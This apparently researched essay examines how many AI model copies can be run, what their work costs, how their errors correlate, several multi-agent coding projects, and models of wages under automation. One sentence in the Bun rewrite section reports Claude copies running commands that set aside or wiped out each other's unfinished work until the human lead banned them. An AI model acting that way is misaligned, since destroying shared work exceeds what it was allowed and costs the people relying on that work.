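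AI companies could make each copy faster, but they would have to run fewer of them. Before a chip can write a token, it must read the model's numbers from memory. In Epoch AI's example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model, has a trillion of these numbers, which take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can read 576 terabytes a second, so it takes about 0.87 milliseconds to read the whole model, whether it is writing the next token for one user or for five hundred. Serving many users together, which engineers call batching, spreads that reading time over all of them.

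Each user still adds some work. The rack has to store and reread a record of that user's session so far, called the cache, and do the arithmetic for that user's tokens. If B users each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000 back, the time in milliseconds to serve them all is about

t = max(869 + 0.5B, 1.5B)

where the first expression is the time spent moving data and the second the time spent on arithmetic. The two happen side by side, so the slower one decides. With 10 users, t is 874 milliseconds. Each user gets about 1,140 tokens a second and the rack writes 11,400 in total. With 869 users, t is 1.3 seconds. Each user's speed has dropped by a third, to 770 tokens a second, but the rack now writes 667,000. Beyond that point arithmetic is the limit. The total stops growing, and every extra user slows down all the others.

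Real racks are slower than this. Epoch compared its formulas with measured results and found that racks reached 65% of their rated speed at arithmetic and 30% at moving data, and lost about another 5 milliseconds at every step. Engineers can recover some of this speed by using a small model to predict the next few tokens and the large one to check them in a single pass, which can raise total output by 1.6 to 2 times.

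Measurements of newer hardware show that running each copy faster can sharply reduce total output. On 23 November 2026 MLCommons, an industry body that runs standard hardware tests, published results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) compares those results at two settings. With five requests at a time, each received 161 tokens a second and the system produced 804 a second in total. With 1,536 requests, each received 32 tokens a second and the system produced 48,929. Making every copy five times as fast therefore reduced total output by more than 98%, although an operator could also choose a setting in between.

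*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) models the trade-off between the number of copies and their speed. It is a supplement to AI 2027, the April 2025 scenario in which AI companies automate their own research. It considers 1,000 inference units of a kind that a leading company might design by 2027, each as powerful as a hundred H100s. Together they could run 440,000 copies of a very large model at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350. The fast copies are 30 times as quick, but their combined output is only about a fifteenth as large. A company would accept that loss only for work in which each step depends on the one before, such as a long proof. The slow copies would be better for tasks that can be done in parallel, such as preparing ten thousand tax returns.

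For the leading company's own research, Dean chose a middle option of 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second in early 2027 and 600,000 at 430 by the end of that year. These copies would use 6% of the company's compute. Dean's forecast of chip production rests on industry data, but the copy numbers and speeds also depend on the scenario's very rapid progress in AI, including a model that becomes far more capable while shrinking to a fifth of its size. No leading model in Epoch's spring 2026 figures reached a third of 230 tokens a second, though a company can run copies faster for its own staff than for the public.

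Token speeds also offer a rough check on counting workers by the hour. A copy that writes 45 tokens a second produces about 3.9 million in a day. That is 16 days' worth of human thought, or between half a day and five days of software work at GPT-5's rate of token use. Counting by hours, a copy that runs all day does three eight-hour days of work, which is within the software range. So Li and Bye's conversion is not an obvious exaggeration for tasks the copies can do, but it could be several times too high or too low.

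### The price of an hour's work

GPT-5 cost $10 per million output tokens in 2025. Epoch AI pointed out that, at that price, a software task that takes a person an hour cost $1 to $10, while an engineer might earn $50 to $100 for it.

That figure leaves out the cost of processing input. An agent works in many small steps, and the model's input at each step includes the whole session so far, including the instructions, the files it has opened and everything it has already tried. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many different models, compared with 1.4 trillion for people, and that most of the agents' tokens were text they had already processed. Providers charge for text that is still in the cache, though less than for new text.

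Some Apple engineers could reportedly use up to $300 of tokens a day. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that this would buy about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, or 25 million from Kimi K2.6, if the model reads 25 tokens for each one it writes and most of the tokens it reads are cached. A million output tokens therefore cost about $60 from Claude and $12 from Kimi, including the cost of the input tokens. If an hour's task still takes 100,000 to 1 million output tokens, it costs $6 to $60 with Claude and $1.20 to $12 with Kimi. The low end is well below an engineer's hourly pay, but the high end overlaps with it.

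Failures raise the cost further. Suppose that an attempt costs $20 and succeeds half the time, and that an engineer paid $80 an hour spends 15 minutes checking each one. Checking adds $20 per attempt, and a good result takes two attempts on average, so the finished task costs $80. That is the same as paying the engineer for the hour it would take to do the task alone. The agent becomes cheaper than the engineer again if a program can do the checking, which may be one reason why coding was among the first kinds of work that companies gave to agents.

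Estimates of how quickly these costs are falling differ widely. David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter over the past three years, or 13-fold a year. That is four times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing fell and 18 times as fast as the cost of lithium batteries. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a far slower decline in 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Prices for the same model fell by about 10% a year, and prices adjusted for quality roughly halved. The price of a completed task stopped falling because models that reason at length use more tokens, which offset the lower price per token.

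At Epoch's rate, a task that costs $10 would cost about 80 cents a year later. At Zhu's quality-adjusted rate it would cost a little under $5, and under the per-task result it would still cost $10. The estimates probably differ partly because some buyers are content with last year's quality and can switch to a much cheaper model, while others always want the best answer and pay for all the extra reasoning. Zhu's figure is also sensitive to the choice of tests. Dropping those whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it shifted the yearly price change by two thirds of its original size.

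### Memory, chips and power

Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The figure for agents is higher because it uses an index from Li (2026), *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, which rates chips on their memory and how fast they exchange data, as well as on operations per second. Newer chips have improved most in what agents need. Epoch expects the 4.6-fold pace to slow.

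Agents need so much memory because their sessions are long. Epoch AI estimates that the GB200 and GB300 chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could generate about 20 billion tokens a second with a model like Kimi K2.6 if each request were 8,000 tokens long. At 128,000 tokens, which is closer to a long coding session, the same chips could generate 500 million, a fortieth as many. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long sessions of this kind have grown rapidly since Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code became popular in November 2025, and that they dominated traffic on commercial systems by August 2026. An estimate that assumes short chats will therefore greatly overstate how many agents the same chips can run.

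The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, as Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. The total computing power of shipped TPUs, the chips Broadcom builds for Google, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

In April 2025, Dean forecast that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year through 2027, somewhat slower than the 2.6-fold rise in the year to mid-2026. Dean expected the main limits to be high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and advanced packaging, in which TSMC joins memory and processor into one unit. Silicon wafers would be plentiful until after 2027, Dean thought, when they too would begin to limit production. Memory did become the bottleneck, which is why Li and Bye could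 use it to count chips.

Finished chips also need electricity. Dean forecasts that AI data centres will draw about 60 gigawatts worldwide by the end of 2027, with 50 gigawatts of that in the United States, or around 3.5% of the country's generating capacity. That share is modest, but each data centre needs its power at one site, and its chips sit idle until the site is connected to the grid. Li and Bye warn that construction delays could hold back the hardware they count, and in November 2026 voters in dozens of US towns backed restrictions on new sites. Power has become scarce enough to change how engineers rate hardware. Artificial Analysis' *All articles* introduces a test that replays real coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve per megawatt with each running at an acceptable speed.

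### Shortage now, glut later?

In May 2026 Epoch AI warned that a compute shortage was near or had already begun. Inference capacity for a model of fixed size was growing by a factor of 3.4 a year. There was no precise measure of demand, but the number of tokens processed had grown about tenfold in a year, both at Google and across all providers. If both rates continued, the ratio of demand to supply would roughly triple every year.

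Software engineers alone could use much of the capacity. The world has about 30 million of them, and just under half used AI daily in mid-2025. If all those daily users consumed as many tokens as staff at Meta or the heaviest users at Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. Nvidia's newest chips could supply only 500 million a second in long sessions. Anthropic had already cut its customers' quotas at peak hours and rewarded them for working at other times. Epoch expected the largest models to get more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones, which improve so fast that those users might hardly notice the change.

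The estimate is rough because it uses today's heaviest users as a guide to everyone else, and because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind the token counts are. Model size matters because a tenfold rise in tokens takes much less chip capacity if the tokens come from small models than if they come from large ones. Still, the warning has held up so far. In mid-November demand still exceeded supply, according to the chip overview in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and OpenAI's researchers had recently been doubling their use of coding agents about every month.

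By October the same organisation was asking whether there would be enough work for all the agents. The two concerns are compatible, because the May article covered chips already sold and the October one covered chips that manufacturers will keep shipping until the end of 2027. Li and Bye assumed that only 20% of the compute would serve paying customers, which at current prices would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue has been growing about fivefold a year and will reach roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if that continues. To sell that share of the compute at today's prices, they would need two and a half to five times as much revenue as the trend implies.

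Today's prices are unlikely to last, though. If the cost of a given quality of work keeps falling at anything like Epoch's rate, each agent will bring in much less money, and total revenue will hold up only if customers buy far more work. They may well do so, since many people would pay $1 for an analysis they would never have commissioned at $100. But demand for some work is limited even at very low prices, because a firm whose accounts are already in order doesn't need them done again.

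Annual revenue of $2.6 to $5.3 trillion would equal $26,000 to $53,000 for each of the 100 million knowledge workers in the United States, though customers in other countries would pay a good part of it. Some employers already allow more than that. An Apple engineer who used the full $300 allowance every working day would spend about $75,000 a year on tokens. Apple can justify the expense for highly paid people whose work AI does unusually well, but the revenue Li and Bye describe would require similar spending for bookkeepers, claims handlers and office managers too.

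## Do a million copies of one model do the work of a million people?

Employers will keep paying for a million copies only if the copies produce roughly what a million people would. Copies come closest to this when each has a separate job and somebody can easily check the result, as when each copy keeps the ledgers of a different firm. When copies share one job, they can repeat or undo each other's work, and when they check each other they tend to miss the same faults. Even so, in 2026 a few dozen copies finished a software project that by one estimate would have taken three engineers a year.

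### Copying a worker, a team or a firm

Dwarkesh Patel argued in a January 2025 essay, *What fully automated firms will look like*, that people underestimate AI because they focus on how clever one model will be and forget that anyone who has the model's file can copy it. The essay, which he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, is about future systems that can do basically anything a person can. Patel was only 25% sure that it roughly described how firms made up of such systems would work.

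A company that wants a second engineer as good as its best one has to find, hire and train that person. If its best engineer were an AI system, the company could copy it, including the judgement and habits that nobody has written down. The company could also afford much deeper training, because it would pay once for all the copies instead of once for each recruit. If teaching a model every detail of the company's software cost $10 million, the cost spread over a million copies would be $10 each.

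Patel applies the same reasoning to teams. Copies of a small group with complementary skills could work on a thousand projects at once. Google's chief executive can't answer every customer's message or review every code change, but copies of an AI chief executive could do both, and they would all want the same thing. Human firms lose a good deal because employees pursue their own goals or misunderstand what management wants. Patel expects firms without those losses to grow much larger. A successful firm could also copy itself in full, which no company made of people can do.

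However, copying preserves weaknesses as well as strengths. If a team underestimates legal risk, every copy of it will do the same on its own project. Patel accepts the related danger that a very large firm run as a single mind could drift away from what customers want. Such a firm would still need profits and losses to correct it.

### Merging what the copies learn

Copies can already share notes. Before dozens of copies of Claude rewrote Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, its creator Jarred Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude. Claude then turned the discussion into a written guide for the later copies (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). Notes like these spread within minutes, but they contain only what someone could put into words.

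Retraining on records of the copies' work is slower but can turn experience into lasting skill. Patel's example is Tesla's driving software, which can learn from the records of millions of drivers. With office work, somebody has to sort the good records from the bad, because a record of a copy confidently giving wrong tax advice could teach the next model to make the same mistake.

A more ambitious method would change the model's numbers, called weights, directly. Suppose that n copies each train on a different job, and that job i changes the original weights W by an amount Δᵢ. The merged model could be

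W + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)/n

Averaging the weight changes from a thousand jobs shrinks each lesson to a thousandth of its size, unless other jobs change the same weights in the same direction. Adding the changes without dividing keeps the lessons at full size, but two jobs that need opposite changes to the same weight will then interfere with each other. Researchers have combined small sets of specialised models in roughly this way. Merging the lessons from a million jobs while the copies are still working remains speculation.

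Patel also suggests that copies could exchange their internal representations, the long lists of numbers a model computes before writing a word, and so almost never misunderstand each other. An argument against this, in a footnote to the essay, is that having to put a thought into a few tokens forces the sender to work out what matters. The copies that rewrote Bun coordinated through text files and shared code.

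### Ten checkers and one fault

Suppose ten bookkeepers check the same accounts and each misses 10% of the errors. If they miss errors independently, the chance that all ten miss a particular error is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Ten copies of a model that behave identically all miss the same 10%, so the other nine catch nothing that the first one missed.

Real copies vary a little, because a model picks its tokens partly at random and each copy may see different files. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for the cases in between. If two checkers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the faults, and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

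p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

When each misses 10%, the pair misses 1% of faults at a correlation of 0, 5.5% at 0.5 and the full 10% at 1.

Models from rival companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one collection of tests and 60% on another, at least about twice the baseline rate. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, so better models may not solve the problem. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

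Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what several models' opinions are worth together. Nine models from seven families, meaning product lines such as Claude or Gemini, judged 1,000 pairs of sentences. They had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, the number of independent votes among them is

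k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli found a φ of 0.391, so the nine judges carried 2.18 votes. By the same formula, a million such judges would carry 2.56.

People share blind spots too. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the models. The comparison probably favours people, because their own majority defined the right answers. The gap looks larger in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, while earlier research on human forecasters usually found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

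Sameness also limits how many different ideas the copies can produce. Kohli cites *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 study by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, which found strikingly similar outputs on open-ended tasks, both within and across model families. A firm that asks a thousand copies to name a new product may get the same few names over and over.

### One agent against a team

Copies that work together also have to use tokens to keep each other informed. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, giving single agents and teams the same tools, prompts and total compute. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On web browsing, a team whose agents exchanged messages directly scored 9.2% higher. But on a planning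 game in which each step limits the next, every kind of team scored 39 to 70% lower than a single agent.

Part of that loss comes from the fixed budget, because each agent gets only a fraction of the tokens and uses some of them on messages. A company with spare chips could give every agent a full budget, so the comparison understates the value of teams to anyone who cares more about speed than cost. Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of the tasks. As models improve, some jobs that now need a team may need only one copy.

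When agents worked separately and nobody checked their results before combining them, mistakes multiplied 17.2-fold by the final answer. When a coordinator checked the work, mistakes multiplied only 4.4-fold.

*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that most teams of agents did worse than a single agent, although it used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. It compared one agent with six kinds of team on 3,302 problems in reasoning, coding and tool use. The single agent got 76.7% right. One team got 79.7%, and the other five scored 1.7 to 8.8 points below the single agent. One of those five, ChatEval, whose members discuss their answers, used more than four times as many tokens as the single agent. On 371 of its arithmetic problems, discussion turned 36 right answers into wrong ones and only 6 wrong answers into right ones.

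Teams can still beat a lone agent while using fewer tokens. On a separate test of searching the web and reading files, the best team had a controller that planned each task and handed out the parts. It got 46.7% right in a single run, against 37.6% for the lone agent, and used about a quarter fewer tokens. But *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, describes 2025 research that often found minimal gains over one agent in seven popular systems for running teams. Typical faults were vague roles, information that never reached the agent that needed it, and stopping too early.

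### A compiler and two rewrites

Large software projects better show what many copies can do with a good set-up. In early 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that turns code in the language C into instructions for a chip. His *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks cost just under $20,000 and produced 100,000 lines of code. The compiler could build a working version of the Linux operating system and passed 99% of the tests in most standard test suites. To avoid duplicate work, each copy claimed a task by writing a small file, and the others chose something else.

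This arrangement worked well while there were many separate tests to fix. Then the copies started on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which is one giant task. All sixteen hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so they got no further than one copy would have.

Carlini solved the problem by using GCC, an established compiler written by people. A program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with Claude's compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault was in the files Claude's compiler had handled, so each copy could look for a different bug in different files. The finished compiler still had serious limits. Its output was less efficient than what GCC produced with all of GCC's optimisations switched off, and new features frequently broke old ones. Chris Lattner, who created the Swift programming language, reviewed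 the code and was generally impressed. According to Willison's (2026) summary of the review in *The Claude C Compiler*, AI automates the writing of code and makes design more important.

The rewrite of Bun in May 2026 was larger. Bun's 535,496 lines of code were in Zig, in which programmers manage memory by hand, and Sumner wanted them in Rust, which prevents many memory errors. Up to 64 copies of a pre-release Claude Fable 5 worked for 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000 at list prices. For much of the work they were in groups of four: one copy wrote a change, two looked for reasons why it was wrong, and one applied the corrections. Within about two minutes of starting, copies were running commands that set aside or wiped out each other's unfinished work, and Sumner had to ban those commands.

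Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The 64 copies did those three years of engineering in 11 days, which is the pace of about 100 engineers, or 1.6 per copy. A copy that runs day and night works as many hours as 4.2 employees, so each copy did a little over a third as much per hour as an engineer. This figure is rough because it leaves out Sumner's supervision time and relies on an Anthropic employee's estimate about an Anthropic model. But 100 newly hired engineers could not have finished in 11 days, because they would have needed longer than that to learn the code.

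GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agents, moving it from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that this took about three and a half months, $120,000 in tokens and roughly three weeks of one engineer's time. That engineer, Stephen Toub, thought a whole team would once have needed a year or two. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) presents it as a rewrite that GitHub could not have afforded before agents.

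GitHub advertised the project as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, says this is true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the parts that connect it to other programs. Nobody read all 800,000 lines. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the agents' changes went in as 128 batches while GitHub kept releasing new versions. Replacing a product piece by piece while customers use it may partly explain why the job took much longer than Bun's.

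### Which work divides

Both rewrites had an unusual advantage because the old program defined what the new one should do. Bun also had a test suite with more than a million checks, so a copy could test its change within minutes. Engineer's Codex argues that new products suit agents less well, because no test can settle how an app should feel or whether it needs a given feature. Agents can still write most of the code for a new product. OpenAI's *harness engineering* describes one of about a million lines that coding agents wrote in five months, but three engineers directed them throughout.

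Work divides well among copies when the pieces don't depend on each other and somebody can quickly tell whether each piece is right, as with tax returns, insurance claims and most translation. A million copies doing the accounts of a million firms don't need to coordinate. It is harder to divide work when each step depends on the one before, as in much research. It is also harder when every part has to express the same judgement, as in a company's strategy, where several copies can each draft a version but somebody still has to choose one.

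### When the one model is wrong or missing

Even when work is divided perfectly, copies of the same model can all make the same mistake. Suppose 10,000 firms have to apply a new tax rule, and each reader has a 10% chance of misunderstanding it. If each firm has its own accountant and the accountants err independently, about 1,000 firms will get it wrong. If all the firms use the same model, there is a 10% chance that all 10,000 get it wrong and a 90% chance that none do.

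The average number of mistakes is 1,000 in both cases, but shared mistakes are harder to detect. When 1,000 firms err, the tax office can spot them because their returns look odd beside the other 9,000, whereas a mistake made by every firm looks like normal practice. Identical copies also help fraudsters, because a false invoice that fools one copy will probably fool the rest. But once somebody notices the fault, the developer can correct it for all 10,000 firms at once, which is much easier than retraining 1,000 accountants.

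A model can also become unavailable, which stops every copy at once, whereas illness rarely keeps more than a few of a firm's employees at home on the same day. In June 2026 US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to an October 2026 analysis in *Lawfare*. A firm that has kept its accountants can manage, if imperfectly, without the model, but one that let them go years earlier would have nobody who remembers how to do the work.

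Switching to a rival model is a good remedy for this kind of failure. Notes and instructions written for one model are plain text that another can read, and a firm can run an open-weight model on its own hardware. But chips are already scarce, so if a leading provider failed, its competitors could not take on all its customers.

### Varied prompts, specialists and rivals

Variety does much less to prevent shared errors. When Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the possible answers and made the models' word choice more random, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.15 to 2.18 independent votes. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the figure to 1.94. Keeping only the best model from each family left seven judges and lowered it to 1.93, because the best models made mistakes on the same hard items.

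Specialised versions of one model may keep their parent's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* includes two of Meta's Llama models, a text model and a later one that also handles images and appears to build on it. When both were wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time. Training copies on very different experience might do more to reduce shared mistakes, and Kohli leaves open whether specialist training can help. Halving the correlation between the nine judges would raise their worth to about 3.5 votes.

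The best evidence on rival models comes from Gorbett and colleagues, who tested 15 open-weight models from five families on true-or-false claims. They read the models' verdicts from internal activity instead of text. Pairing models from different families rather than the same family cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the verdicts, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

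The formula for two checkers explains why. Correlation accounted for only about half of the shared mistakes, and the models' individual error rates accounted for the rest. Across all pairs of models, the share of false claims that both accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%. An employer who wants a second opinion should therefore care more about the checker's accuracy than about which company made it.

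Voting has the same weakness. On the Colombian law questions, at least one of 15 models was right 98.4% of the time, but the majority was right only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found some open-ended mathematics and coding problems that none of its 67 models solved, so voting could not solve them either. On multiple-choice questions, at least one model was nearly always right, so a mixture of models could help if somebody knew which one to trust on each question.

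The software projects relied on checks other than a model's opinion. In Bun, copies of the same Claude model caught many of each other's errors, partly because each reviewer saw only the proposed change, without the writer's reasoning, and was told to assume the change was wrong. The test suite then caught many more, but 19 known faults got past both. Most were in code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently, and human translators could make the same mistake. Accountants can similarly check their records against bank statements. Legal advice and hiring decisions have no equivalent check, and a second copy's agreement adds little there.

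## What happens to pay when labour can be copied, and who receives the income?

When copies can do a task as well as people, and anyone can run more of them, pay for the task should fall towards the cost of running a copy. Economists who model this mostly accept that, but they disagree about overall pay. Some expect it to end up higher than before AI, while others expect it to fall below what a person needs to live on. The outcome depends largely on how scarce chips remain and how much work the copies can't do.

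### A $5 copy and a $50 worker

The basic argument has four premises. First, a copy does the task as well as the worker. Second, the employer cares only about the result and its price. Third, anyone who wants another copy can run one at the same cost. Fourth, employers compete, so none can keep paying far more than its rivals for the same work. If all four hold, nobody can go on earning more for the task than it costs to run a copy.

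Suppose a copy does an hour's work for $5 and a worker earns $50 for the same work. The first employer to switch saves $45 an hour and can undercut its competitors, which then have to switch too or cut their workers' pay. A worker who wants to keep the task can charge no more than $5. Normally a shortage of trained people would push pay back up, but here employers can fill any shortage with copies.

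These premises often hold only in part. If a supervisor on $50 an hour spends 12 minutes checking each hour of the copy's work, that adds $10 and brings the copy's cost to $15 an hour, so a worker can charge up to $15 too. If the worker also does twice as much in an hour as the copy, the limit rises to $30. The limit applies to each task rather than to a person's whole job, so an insurance adviser might earn less for logging claims but as much as before for negotiating disputes.

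Siqi Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, writes the limit as

W ≤ λ × k × r

where W is the hourly wage, λ is the number of copy-hours that match one hour of the worker's time, k is the compute that a copy uses in an hour, and r is the rent for a unit of compute. At 2024–25 prices, this gives a limit of about $1 to $10 an hour for tasks that need a frontier model and 5 to 20 cents where a small model will do. These figures are only illustrations. The studies behind them measured how much faster people worked with AI's help, which is weak evidence of how many copies it takes to replace someone.

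Under the formula, pay wouldn't fall to zero, because chips and electricity cost money. If the rent for compute doubles, so does the limit on pay. That rent depends on what else the chips could be used for.

### Comparative advantage while chips are scarce

The economics blogger Noah Smith makes the best-known case for optimism in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, published in 2024 and reissued with clarifications in 2026. Smith imagines an AI system that does everything better than people. A certain amount of compute can provide a medical appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's is worth only $200. But the same compute could do electrical engineering worth $2,000, so it goes to engineering and the human doctor sees the patient.

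Economists call this comparative advantage, meaning that each producer does the work in which it gives up least. It protects the doctor only while compute is expensive. The human appointment is worth a fifth of the AI one, so the doctor can charge at most a fifth of the AI's price, and never more than the $200 the human appointment is worth.

| What the compute could earn elsewhere | AI's price for $200 worth of care | Most the doctor can charge |
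|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $400 | $200 |
| $1,000 | $200 | $200 |
| $500 | $100 | $100 |
| $150 | $30 | $30 |

As companies build more chips, they run out of engineering jobs worth $2,000 and turn to less valuable ones. The doctor's pay doesn't fall until compute earns less than $1,000 elsewhere. After that, it falls whenever the price of compute does.

Smith answers that plentiful AI makes society richer, and richer people find more uses for it, so the value of its best uses keeps rising however many chips exist. But the doctor's pay depends on the value of the least valuable job that still gets a chip. To keep that value from falling, equally valuable new uses must appear as fast as new chips, and the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026.

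Smith accepts that the protection could also fail if data centres compete with people for energy and land. People can live without compute, but not without these. Horses lost their place partly because the land for their stables became more valuable for other things. If more energy were all it took to make more compute, AI's owners could bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford food. Smith thinks this is unlikely, because chip factories have their own bottlenecks and most governments would step in. In the reissued post, Smith still favours legal limits on how much energy and land data centres use.

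Even where it holds, comparative advantage guarantees only that people will have something useful to do. As *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out, it doesn't determine how many jobs there will be, what they will pay or who will get the gains. *AGI will not make labor worthless* is more hopeful, but concedes that the guaranteed work might not pay enough to buy food. Steve Newman's reply to Smith, *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, objects that the theory depends on simplifying assumptions that strong AI would break. One is surely that the supply of each producer is fixed, since a company earning $2,000 from a unit of compute will build more compute.

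The damage may therefore appear in pay before unemployment. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models AI that is only as competent as an average person working alone. Because anyone can reproduce this AI, output rises, prices fall, and people's wages fall even though they stay in work.

### If compute could do every job

In *We Won't be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025) asks what happens to pay if compute grows without limit and can do every kind of work, including physical work through machines. Restrepo is a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. The model divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food or energy, must expand for the economy to keep growing, and its price rises without limit if it doesn't. Supplementary work can stay the same size while everything else grows. Restrepo's examples include crafts, hospitality and customer support.

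By Smith's logic, people might specialise in some of the bottleneck work and leave the rest to AI. Restrepo shows why this can't last. If only people grew food while compute expanded everything else, food would become so valuable that somebody would put chips to work on farming. Compute therefore ends up in every kind of bottleneck work, with or without people beside it. In the simplest case, where all work is of this kind, total output becomes

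Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute it would take to replace all the workers, and A is what one unit of compute produces. A worker who would take ten units to replace earns 10A, the value of the compute that the worker saves.

Workers receive H/(Q + H) of all income. If H is 100 units, their share is half when Q is also 100, a tenth when Q is 900 and a hundredth when Q is 9,900. Their pay is the same in all three cases because the growth comes from compute, whose owners receive the resulting income. Workers can't avoid this through supplementary work, because anyone paid more than the cost of the compute needed to replace them would lose the job to it.

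Restrepo's model also helps to judge Smith's claim about abundance. The value of compute falls as chips multiply, but it levels off above zero. In a second version of the model, copies also do research, and each unit of compute produces more as knowledge grows. The formulas then imply that pay rises, but output rises faster, so the workers' share still shrinks towards zero.

Restrepo also proves that total wages end up higher than in an economy without AI. In principle, workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they always had, so a competitive economy outside it can't pay workers less in total. Individual workers can still lose, and the proof compares full automation only with no automation. In *Discussion*, their published comments on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers would gain if the economy went from today's partial automation to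 full automation, because wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job.

The proof also holds only if labour and compute are the only scarce inputs. If people in the zone without AI have to outbid data centres for land and energy, they can end up poorer. Restrepo answers that income from wages and land together would still rise, but tenants who own no land would receive none of the land income. Matthew Barnett is more pessimistic about wages. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, from January 2025, Barnett guessed that there was a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence level within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

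Pay could take very different paths on the way to full automation. If chips are scarce, firms automate the tasks that need least compute first, and workers gradually move to the others. Their pay dips during each move, but without sudden jumps, and firms automate the last task only when the cost of compute has fallen to what workers earn for it. Total wages rise throughout. If chips are plentiful but nobody knows how to automate the last task, its pay can stay high until a new model can do it, and then drop at once. In the talk *The economics of transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek similarly says that wages in general will probably rise until automation passes some threshold and then suddenly collapse. High and rising pay is therefore poor evidence that an occupation is safe from automation.

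### If physical work is harder to automate

Many things that people find easy, such as walking across a cluttered room or folding a shirt, take machines far more computation than logic or arithmetic does. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Marc Bara (2025) adds the paradox to Restrepo's framework by assuming that physical tasks require much more compute than cognitive ones.

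In Bara's numerical example, output depends equally on the two kinds of work:

Y = C^0.5 × P^0.5

where C is cognitive work and P is physical work. Compute grows by about 22% a year, and replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much of it as replacing an hour of cognitive work. Cognitive work becomes fully automated after 11.5 years, and the labour share settles near one half. Physical work follows after about 92 years, and the labour share then falls to zero. If some essential physical task could never be automated, the share would stay at one half permanently.

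In this type of formula, each input's share of income equals its exponent. Workers receive half the income in the example because physical work has an exponent of 0.5, and an exponent of 0.2 would have given them a fifth. The dates likewise depend on the assumed growth rate of computing capacity. The world's raw AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, and at that pace the example's 92 years would shrink to about 19. The example also covers only half a million full-time workers.

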